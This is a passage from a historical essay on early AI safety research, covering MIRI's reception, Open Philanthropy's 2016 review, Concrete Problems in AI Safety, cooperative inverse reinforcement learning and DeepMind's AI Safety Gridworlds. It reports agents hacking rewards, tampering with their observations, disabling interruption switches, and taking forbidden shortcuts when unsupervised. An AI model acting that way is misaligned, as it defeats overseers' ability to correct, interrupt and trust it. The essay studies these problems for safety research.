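The effect on MIRI's academic standing is harder to separate from the other things that kept it apart from universities. A public grant normally means that a panel of specialists has approved the work, and other academics treat it as a mark of quality. MIRI's donors mostly judged it by its essays and its people. Open Philanthropy was the first funder known to have commissioned outside experts to review its papers, in 2016, three years after MIRI turned to mathematics.

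Donors could also push the other way. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute's staff that he was waiting for something impressive, such as patents or publications outside philosophy. They replied that they were trying to publish in academic journals partly to prove themselves. They were warier of patents and products, because knowledge that helped anyone build AGI might work against their mission.

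By 2017, after private money had reached universities, Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some applicants were describing their proposals in terms of AI safety and then doing research they would have done anyway. Donors to MIRI did not have this worry because MIRI worked only on AI safety.

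## Did mainstream machine learning ignore the work, and if so why?

Mainstream machine learning mostly ignored the work. None of the formal safety papers described so far appeared in the main programme of NIPS or ICML, and almost everything the theorists published at respected theory conferences was about learning. Most machine learning researchers probably never opened the safety papers. In 2016, however, a grant-maker asked twelve people to read some of MIRI's recent work closely, and most of them were unimpressed. An explanation for the neglect has to account for both the lack of readers and the reaction of these few.

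### Counting the papers

To measure the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for academic work published between 1985 and 2019 on eleven subjects, from AI ethics to reward hacking. Research grew markedly from 2015, mainly because of interpretability, which tries to explain why a trained system gives the answers it does. Value alignment and safe exploration also grew, from a low base. There was still little work in 2019 on interruptibility and reward hacking, the subjects closest to the early theorems.

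These counts are only a rough guide to how many people read the early papers, and they miss some of the papers. Juric and colleagues refined their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, but that doesn't measure how many relevant papers the terms missed. A search for "reward hacking" could easily miss a 2011 paper about delusion boxes. Juric and colleagues also warn that a considerable amount of interesting research never reached a peer-reviewed outlet, and that some of it exists only in blog posts and their comments. The early groups therefore did more than the databases show. But academics search those databases, and reward tampering and shutdown barely appeared in them.

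The informal arguments reached more people than the theorems. In the 2009 edition of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed whether AI could end the human race. They mentioned Omohundro's worry about a harmless-looking chess program and Yudkowsky's view that designers should build friendliness in from the start. The passage comes near the end of a very long book, and many courses probably never got that far. Still, students could read about the worry there before Ring, Orseau or Dewey had published any mathematics about it, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

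### The panel at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had also considered the long-term effects of AI on society, through a panel that its president, Eric Horvitz, set up in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz, Thomas Dietterich and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. They were established AI researchers, and none belonged to the four groups. After several months of email and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The organisers chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

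Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's co-chairs, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall of an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The other two subgroups studied such challenges, including malware that learns about its victims and liability when an autonomous system does harm.

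The summary names Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Omohundro or Yudkowsky. Some members may have read the latter two, since the panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the summary treats loss of control as a fear of the public, novelists and futurists. The panel still wanted more research on how to verify the range of behaviours a complex system might show. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on its possible forms. This research agenda was close to the work the theorists began to publish two years later.

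The panel was prominent. IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) lists an hour-long session on it at one of the field's largest meetings, and Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a much longer Stanford project back to it. According to the blog post *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*, the Stanford project's panel found no cause for concern in its first report, in 2016, that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, which was nearly the same as the official view seven years earlier.

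### Twelve reviewers and five results

The most direct evidence of how outsiders judged the mathematics comes from Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI before its 2016 grant. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff, both to learn what one more researcher might contribute and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser.

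| Result | Subject | Verdict of the outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Proof-checking software that reasons about proof-checking software | New, well written and difficult |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Provisional probabilities for mathematical statements | Apparently correct, weakly motivated |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning which forecaster to trust when results arrive ever later | Easy to obtain, with gaps in the proofs |
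| *Optimal Predictors* | Approximate predictions of what computations will output | Very mixed |
| Logical induction | The market in mathematical statements | None, because MIRI asked for confidentiality |

Four advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the first four results, with two of them reading each one. Eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, assessed the same results. Daniel Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions. Open Philanthropy called the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the first paper as a notable exception. It thought the results together were comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without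 a supervisor.

The first paper reviewed in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) concerns HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a copy of HOL inside HOL, as a step toward software that would install a new version of itself only after checking a proof about it. Löb's theorem stops a logic from trusting all of its own proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this by assuming that certain enormous infinite sets exist. If the inner copy proves a statement using $n$ of these sets, the outer system accepts the statement by assuming $n+1$. A program that starts with ten can therefore trust a successor that has nine, and so on. The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away and called the paper an important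 milestone, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

*Inductive Coherence* describes a program that gives every arithmetical statement a probability at stage 1 and revises it at each later stage until the answers settle. One professor who reviewed it asked why the properties MIRI had proved were the ones that mattered, and noted that the running time grows double-exponentially. If stage $n$ took $2^{2^n}$ steps, for example, stage 5 would take about 4 billion steps and stage 6 about 18 billion billion. The professor also suspected that nobody could work out in general how far a given stage was from its final answer, in which case someone who needed a probability today would have no reason to rely on the one they got. After glancing at two or three other MIRI papers, the professor wrote, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science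 sensibilities."

The third paper studies a learner that receives the results of its predictions after increasingly long delays. If the result of prediction $n$ takes $e^n$ steps to arrive, the learner has only about 13 results after a million predictions. No method can do well in general with so little feedback, so Scott Garrabrant, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor assumed that one of the available forecasters was ideal and gave a proof that the learner would eventually match it. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other estimated a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write the argument up correctly, and found apparently repairable errors in the proof of the main theorem. The paper had been online since April, but its gaps became public only through a review that a funder had commissioned.

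The advisers were a little harsher about relevance than about quality. They generally didn't believe that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to reducing the danger, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. One of them expected future systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it was useful, so the Löbian obstacle would hardly arise. Another offered double Q-learning as a model of good research. Ordinary Q-learning bases its target on the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high. If two actions are both worth 0.5 but are estimated at 0.4 and 0.6, it uses 0.6. Double Q-learning corrects this and had improved the performance of working systems.

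### MIRI's answer

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. He also agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was compelling by itself, but MIRI cared about them as a pair. The first gives a way to keep probabilities consistent with logical relations, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The second gives a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The obvious method for doing either job interfered with doing the other, and the effort to reconcile them led to logical induction.

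He disagreed about running time. The ideal reasoners MIRI started from can't be computed at all, so a double-exponential algorithm was progress. He also denied that the third paper had overlooked the simplest standard method, which trusts each forecaster according to its past accuracy. He replied that the paper contains an environment built to defeat that method. In that environment, long runs of outcomes depend on a fair coin, and by the end of a run the standard method is nearly certain of whichever side came up.

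Responding to the remark about computer science sensibilities, Soares accepted that MIRI thought differently from most of the field. MIRI chose questions that didn't suit established methods because it expected some of them to be easy once somebody tried. He called this picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". He traced the deeper disagreement to two judgements. MIRI thought that it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. The advisers were less convinced of both. A referee can't settle either question by reading one paper, so better papers might not have changed the verdict on relevance much.

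Before the reviews came in, Soares had also written down a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call *Inductive Coherence* good, 8% for the paper on delays and 10% for the HOL paper. He correctly expected a cool reception overall but was wrong about the HOL paper, which did best. He had also written that serious technical flaws would surprise him.

Open Philanthropy recorded that MIRI had predicted a lukewarm response whether or not it had made real progress, because reviewers would need much longer conversations to see the point. Since MIRI expected a lukewarm response either way, getting one isn't evidence for its explanation. The HOL review is evidence against that explanation, because an outsider from the right speciality saw the paper's value without coaching.

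In advance comments that Soares reprinted, Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety mostly looked like conceptual clarity, and gave Armstrong's utility indifference as an example. He thought it had failed to work, but had turned a joke about who holds the off switch into a stated open problem. He expected the methods that would eventually matter to have very simple cores, so that a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". If he was right, academic reviewing is badly suited to the field, because reviewers give credit for difficulty. But important and unimportant simple ideas can look much alike for years, and he offered no quick way to tell them apart.

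The review covered one group and one research programme, so it isn't evidence about the ANU or FHI. It also left out the joint paper on reflective oracles. MIRI had put that paper on its list, and Soares gave it a more than 40% chance of impressing outsiders.

### A word in bad odour

Vincent Müller's 2014 editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, supports the idea that the field's reputation put people off. He thought that discussion of the "singularity" ran on conviction and fervour, which encouraged amateurism and bad-tempered exchanges even in respectable publications. He predicted that the word would become the trademark of an ideology without academic credentials. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made matters worse, often leaving mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.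 It didn't name any researcher who had stayed away for this reason, so this is only the impression of well-placed observers.

A bad reputation didn't stop Google from buying DeepMind, whose goal Hassabis had openly described as AGI. The reviewers of 2016 don't seem to have been prejudiced either. The professor who complained about MIRI's sensibilities also reported being "quite enthusiastic about the general space they were working in". Reputation probably explains why many people never opened the papers, but not why sympathetic readers lost interest in them.

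### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng gave the best-known statement of the view that general AI was too far away to worry about. By February 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports his comment that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he used the same comparison for "evil superintelligence", so he had more in mind than armed robots. Fortune (2016) reports that in March 2016 he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one, although he had sat on the AAAI panel.

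Ng said that the danger was distant and that he didn't "know how to productively work on that" yet. Polling from the time doesn't fit the first point well. Müller and Bostrom had found that technical experts put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050 above 50%, and a researcher who was 30 in 2014 would be 66 by then. Such polls are shaky, and Müller himself asked whether to trust them. He also argued that the date matters less than people think. People would get off a plane if they learnt it had a 3% chance of crashing, so a 3% chance of disaster should be enough to justify some research.

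Ng's other point is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Legg, who expected it much sooner than Ng did, had a similar doubt in 2011, and the advisers' complaint about relevance in 2016 was another version of it. Expecting human-level AI to be far off made it easy to ignore the subject, but people who expected it soon also had reasons to ignore the theorems.

### Did deep learning push the theorists aside?

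Mainstream researchers turned to neural networks after 2012, and the safety papers didn't cover them. The advisers' verdict shows how much this mismatch mattered by 2016. The mismatch can't explain the earlier neglect, though, because the AAAI panel had set the subject aside three years before the image-recognition contest that started the shift.

The success of deep learning made the theorists' models look less relevant, but it also made researchers more worried and the theorists' question more respectable. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that the members had felt no great urgency in 2009, when the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Planning and reasoning methods that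 had always needed a person to supply a description of the world could now get one from a camera. Selman also recommended that designers add provable constraints on a system's behaviour.

He also noted that hardly anybody had predicted the advance, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before it came. The field has a poor record of predicting which approach will matter in 20 years, which is one reason to treat the advisers' judgement of relevance as uncertain. Open Philanthropy itself called that judgement "particularly tentative".

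### Who saw the papers, and what they found there

One exchange in the 2016 review shows how easily work presented at the AGI conference could be missed. An adviser reading the HOL paper declined to give MIRI credit for an idea behind it, parametric model polymorphism, because the idea hadn't yet appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares replied that it had been peer-reviewed and that he and Fallenstein had presented it at AGI-14. The adviser didn't know the paper despite being interested in safety and in regular contact with the field.

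Better venues might not have helped much. Soares expected readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct, wonder whether it was hard, and say that they didn't quite understand the problem or its uses. He based this forecast on reviews that MIRI had already received from IJCAI, and the 2016 reviewers said nearly the same thing.

The authors were partly to blame for the puzzlement. An adviser noted that *Inductive Coherence* doesn't suggest it is about safety, and that MIRI's blog post about it doesn't really explain the connection. Soares acknowledged that the HOL paper leaves out the AI motivation almost entirely. Logicians and learning theorists therefore saw the theorem without knowing why it mattered, as people on MIRI's forums did. The paper on delays also introduced its own notation for a problem that already had a standard one. Soares attributed this to MIRI's researchers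 not being "natives to this subfield".

In a 2024 study of the community's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors argued that AI safety sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, its own research and prize competitions, which reinforce one another. They were describing the much larger community of the 2020s, but smaller versions of most of these existed by 2012. That year the Singularity Institute gave a prize for the best safety paper at a conference, and its supporters followed the conference's papers on LessWrong. People who can get readers, money and recognition in one place have less need to persuade anyone else. This explanation fits MIRI much better than the ANU, where Hutter's students needed academic publications and got them, mostly for work on learning.

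### Machine learning had its own safety problems

Mainstream researchers already studied machines that do damage while they learn. At ICML in 2012, for example, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel showed how an agent could explore while keeping a high probability of being able to return to where it had been, so that a robot wouldn't drive into a crater it couldn't leave. A reader of such work could reasonably think that the field was already handling safety. The theorists and this literature could have helped each other, since Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for Q-learning assume that the agent can undo any mistake, an assumption Moldovan and Abbeel didn't make.

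The two sides expected different failures. In the work on safe exploration, agents have accidents because they lack knowledge, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents tamper with their rewards because they have a great deal of it. No program in 2012 had enough knowledge to do that in any interesting way.

This made the theorists' claims hard to test by the field's usual standard. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how mainstream AI measures progress with shared public benchmarks of what a system can do. Safety researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even under pressure, and an average score can't show that. The paper describes the 2020s, but the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet was already shaping the field in 2012, and the early theorists had nothing they could test on such a benchmark.

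But a lack of experiments alone can't have kept the work out of mainstream machine learning. Leike and Hutter published proofs about uncomputable agents at COLT and UAI, where nobody expected experiments. Reviewers there accepted idealised mathematics about learning because they already agreed that learning was worth studying in that way.

### What got noticed in 2016

Several works from the same year and largely the same circle were received very differently, so comparing them is a rough test of these explanations.

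| Work | Where it appeared | Practical? | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI | Partly: the theorems cover Q-learning and Sarsa | Newspaper headlines, follow-up papers |
| *Logical Induction* | MIRI's website | No | A very favourable review from a respected machine learning researcher |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Preprint | No | Lukewarm reviews |
| Everitt and colleagues on self-modification | AGI-16 | No | No comparable notice outside the field |

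The belief that general AI was far away may explain why so little got noticed before 2014, but it can't account for these differences, because the audience held the same beliefs about all four. Association with MIRI or with talk of superintelligence doesn't account for the differences either. *Safely Interruptible Agents* discussed superintelligence openly and had an author with ties to MIRI, and *Logical Induction* came from MIRI itself.

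The venue may have helped Orseau and Armstrong, since UAI had a far higher standing in machine learning than the AGI conference. A venue can't have helped *Logical Induction*, which no conference had accepted when it impressed its reviewer. That paper is as impractical as *Inductive Coherence*, so theorists could evidently impress a machine learning researcher with an impractical algorithm.

The two successes had different strengths. Orseau and Armstrong proved results about widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, and a reader could check the claim about Sarsa with a table and a few lines of code. Garrabrant and colleagues proved one theorem that implies a long list of desirable properties, the kind of result theorists in any subject admire. The other two papers had neither advantage. Everitt and colleagues' theorem, for example, concerned agents unlike any in use.

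The advisers' own work points the same way. All four co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two others. It appeared that summer and presented safety as a set of problems in machine learning. They thought MIRI had chosen the wrong way to work on safety, but they plainly didn't think the subject was silly or premature. Open Philanthropy shared their intuition that safety research does best when it stays close to the most advanced machine learning. The advisers also had a stake in that opinion, because they had just proposed the alternative.

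The comparison leaves out the possible effect of a famous employer. Newspapers treated Orseau and Armstrong's paper as a story about Google, and would hardly have written about the same theorems from Canberra. *Concrete Problems* also had several Google authors. No 2016 paper from an obscure group dealt with popular algorithms, so it is impossible to separate the effect of a famous company from that of a familiar method.

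## What changed between 2014 and 2016, and what did newcomers take from the earlier papers?

In 2013, people who wanted to do technical work on AI safety had few places to go besides MIRI, FHI and Hutter's group in Canberra. By the end of 2016, researchers at DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and a new centre in Berkeley were also doing this work, and they had restated several of the old problems for machines that engineers could train. Their citations make it possible to check, at least in part, what they took from the theorists.

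### A bestseller with equations in it

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Bostrom argues mostly in prose that a machine far cleverer than people could escape their control, and that its makers might get only one chance to give it the right goals. He puts the mathematics in boxes. One describes an ideal reasoner that, like AIXI, begins by considering every possible world and favours the simple ones. Another, on value learning, uses the formulas from Dewey's 2011 paper for a reward maximiser, an agent with a fixed utility function, and Dewey's own value learner. Bostrom also cites Armstrong's report on utility indifference. The book brought Dewey's equation to many people who would never have opened the AGI-11 proceedings, though Bostrom told readers who disliked formalism that they could skip it.

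Elon Musk recommended the book that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

AI researchers were divided. In April 2014, before Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, Stuart Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, published an article warning against complacency about superintelligent machines. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and denied that it was especially hard to make a machine behave ethically. He suggested choosing some admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They had to be dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate their opinions. Hibbard had used a fixed list of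 people in 2012 for a similar reason. Davis's proposal works only if the machine adopts the instruction as its goal in the sense he intended, and the formal papers were about how to achieve that.

### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Berkeley

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". DeepMind's founders and people from MIRI and FHI spent several days there with senior academic AI researchers, most of whom had never worked on AI safety. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that followed, which called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. The letter didn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so a signature is weak evidence that someone agreed with Bostrom, but the signatures do show that by 2015 researchers could publicly support AI safety work without embarrassment.

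The agenda behind the letter was directly tied to the early papers because Dewey co-wrote it. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They covered economics and law as well as computer science, and adopted MIRI's word "corrigible" in their passage on long-term control. The Future of Life Institute's grants competition came out of the same conference.

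OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. Peter Thiel, once the Singularity Institute's largest donor, was among the backers. OpenAI's founding researchers came from deep learning, and none had written any of the early safety papers. In August 2016, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The new institutions had both money and standing in mainstream machine learning, a combination the older groups had lacked.

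### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed problems they considered ready for experiments. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. They defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorted them by cause. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. Sometimes the designer can judge results well, for instance by asking a person, but it's impractical to do so often. And sometimes the objective is right, but the system learns from poor data or has to learn by trying dangerous things.

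Their running example is a robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A test they proposed | Early safety papers cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase that is in its way | Move a block past vases, in a new layout each time, with no stated penalty for breaking them | Armstrong on low impact; Orseau and Armstrong |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Physics simulations in which an agent can distort its own perceptions | Ring and Orseau, Hibbard, Dewey, Everitt and Hutter, Everitt and colleagues, Yampolskiy |
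| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone with the sweet wrappers | Learn a simple control task while seeing the reward in only 10% of attempts | None |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Toy worlds with catastrophes that a careful agent could foresee | None |
| Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap | A speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent is likely to mislead it | None |

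Amodei and colleagues' discussion of side effects shows how they worked. A designer might penalise an office robot for every difference between the office now and the office at the start, but then the robot would try to stop other people from changing anything. It is better to compare the office with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it. A third idea is to penalise the robot's power to affect things, using a standard measure of how much control its actions give it. But this measure counts a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or leave it alone. They present these ideas as starting points and solve none of the five problems.

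*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* drew on the earlier theoretical work in its discussion of reward hacking, which it called a generalisation of wireheading that can arise in six ways. One is choosing a measure that stops tracking the goal once a system optimises it strongly. For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain. Another is wireheading itself, which Amodei and colleagues thought looked especially difficult to prevent, above all where a person supplies the reward and the agent could gain by coercing them. Because work on the problem had so far been mostly theoretical, they also wanted experimenters to build more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Wireheading, the central problem of the 2011 papers, was now treated as one of six sources of a broader problem. Some of the others already affected working systems, such as advertising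 software that keeps promoting whatever it has promoted before.

By my count, about 20 of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* are to work by the early groups or to Hibbard and Yampolskiy. Most of them are in the discussion of reward hacking or in a short passage near the end on what the paper calls the futurist community. That passage describes MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. Surprisingly, the paper cites neither Omohundro nor *Corrigibility*. Amodei and colleagues also describe "variable indifference", in which an agent doesn't try to influence some chosen part of the world, without crediting Armstrong there, although they cite his 2010 report elsewhere.

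"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) took up some of the earlier theorists' questions but rejected their method. It names informal essays that Steinhardt and Christiano wrote in 2015 as its inspiration, but they and their co-author Amodei also knew the earlier work at first hand. Christiano had helped to produce MIRI's first mathematical result, and Amodei and Steinhardt had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy. Legg and Orseau gave detailed comments on the draft, and Dewey, Jessica Taylor and Marcello Herreshoff also helped.

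*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also distanced itself from *Superintelligence*. It warned that discussion of extreme scenarios could become "unnecessarily speculative", citing Davis and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor. Researchers who doubted Bostrom's scenario could therefore still work on the paper's list of problems, and many did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls the list a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of its problems with real cases to find what such frameworks miss.

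### A game in which only the person knows the goal

The same month, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley released *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a formal theory of value learning that drew much less on the early papers. The paper starts from inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell proposed in 1998 for working out what someone wants by watching what they do. An obvious flaw in using this method to give a robot goals is that a robot that watches people in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself. A less obvious flaw is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, even though this is a slow way to make one cup.

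They therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions. The parameter $\theta$ describes what the human wants. She knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, though it starts with probabilities for each possible value. Nobody has to tell the human to teach or the robot to learn, because each does better if the robot finds out.

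Their example involves office supplies. A human who makes $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples gets $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, so a $\theta$ of 0.49 means that she likes staples very slightly more. She moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. With $\theta$ at 0.49, the sums are:

| What she makes | Worth now | What the robot concludes | What it makes | Worth to her | Total |
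|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | She prefers staples, perhaps strongly | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She likes both about equally | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

If the human ignores the robot, her better move is to make two staples. She gives up 0.02 by making one paperclip and one staple instead, but gains 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best joint strategy has her make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A robot that assumes her demonstrations show her doing the best she can for herself will therefore misinterpret sensible teaching.

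They also tested teaching in a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. A demonstrator that acted only for its own reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little else. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account visited both good areas, and the robot did better afterwards. An algorithm played the human, so the tests show that teaching helps under the model's assumptions, but not whether people teach this way.

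Finding the best pair of strategies is hard in general, but here it reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. The search space was still enormous. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human knows everything relevant to shrink it by an exponential factor. They also removed the need to assume that she is perfectly rational.

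In the Berkeley game, every action the human takes is evidence of what she wants, which is a possible source for the probabilities over utility functions that Dewey had taken as given. But $\theta$, which represents her preferences, never changes, so the robot can't alter what she wants. The model therefore excludes by assumption the problem Armstrong had worried about, in which an agent has a reason to steer its teachers towards easier values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that nobody can program the human to follow her half of the best strategy.

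The paper's reference list contains one work from the early groups, *Superintelligence*. The paper otherwise draws on a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, research on how robots learn from people, and economists' work on how employers give employees the right incentives. Its example of a badly chosen reward, a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt so that it can clean it up again, comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The paper seems to have reached the same problem by a separate route. That doesn't mean its authors were unaware of the early groups' work, because Russell had written the research priorities with Dewey.

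The group's next paper, on the off-switch game, does engage with MIRI's work on corrigibility. Its idea is that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to leave its switch alone. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once is worth 2, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6 if its owner stops it only when the action is bad. This robot also has a reason to mend a broken switch, which Armstrong's indifferent agent lacked. The incentive weakens as the robot becomes surer of what its owner wants or begins to doubt her judgement, so a robot that is confident and wrong may still resist being switched off.

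*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a formal paper about value alignment, appeared at NIPS 2016, a little over two years after *Superintelligence* came out. NIPS had published none of the early theorems.

### The old problems on a grid

In November 2017 DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper with a set of small test worlds, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten. Eight researchers wrote it. Legg, Leike and Everitt had all studied for doctorates under Hutter, and Orseau had written the 2011 papers with Ring. The other four were Miljan Martic, Pedro Ortega, Andrew Lefrancq and Victoria Krakovna, who had helped to found the Future of Life Institute.

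Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a second score, hidden from it, for how well it does what the designers wanted. In some worlds the two differ, and the agent has to do the right thing although its reward is wrong. In others they agree, and the difficulty lies in the world itself. The authors drew on several sources:

| World | Temptation or hazard | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
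| Off-switch | A button that disables the agent's own interruption | Orseau and Armstrong; *Corrigibility* |
| Side effects | A short cut that shoves a box into a corner for good | Amodei and colleagues |
| Absent supervisor | A short cut that costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present | Armstrong; MIRI staff helped to design it |
| Boat race | Points for going back and forth over one marker | An agent that misbehaved in a real video game |
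| Tomato watering | A bucket over the head that makes every plant look watered | Ring and Orseau's delusion box; a suggestion from Toby Ord of FHI |
| Whisky and gold | A drink that gives 5 points and makes the agent stagger | Orseau and Ring, Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues |
| Lava | A bridge that moves after training ends | Machine learning research |
| Friend or foe | An opponent who guesses the agent's choice and hides the prize elsewhere | Machine learning research |
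| Island | Water that destroys the robot | Machine learning research |

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) reports training two recent learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to put on a bucket that hid the dry tomatoes from view, to go back and forth on the boat course instead of finishing laps, to push a box into a bad position, and to take a forbidden short cut when the supervisor was absent. Ring and Orseau had argued in 2011 that a learning agent would tamper with its own observations, and anyone with a computer could now watch this happen. The paper doesn't treat these results as failings of the programs, which had no access to the hidden score.

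In the off-switch world, A2C learned to press the button that disables interruption, while Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts. In the whisky world, however, Rainbow drank the whisky. Q-learning assumes perfect behaviour after each action, so it expects 5 points for the whisky and then the full 50 for the gold. But after the drink, nine moves in ten are random, and the agent wanders, losing a point per step. With the Sarsa rule, which learns from what the agent actually does, Rainbow left the whisky alone. The same assumption that makes Q-learning safe to interrupt therefore keeps it from learning to avoid damaging itself. The earlier papers had studied interruption and self-modification separately, so this conflict was easy to miss.

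The authors also used Omohundro's argument to set priorities. Any agent that seeks reward has a reason to become more robust, so they expected robustness problems to shrink as agents improve. An agent with a faulty reward has no reason to correct it, so those faults need people's attention first. Whether capable agents do become robust without help is an empirical question that the Gridworlds experiments couldn't settle. In the lava world, both programs did very badly when the bridge moved by one square.

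The tests are still in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes testing language models on text versions of these worlds, with prompts that include the grid and the available moves but not the goal or any mention of safety.

### Teaching a backflip

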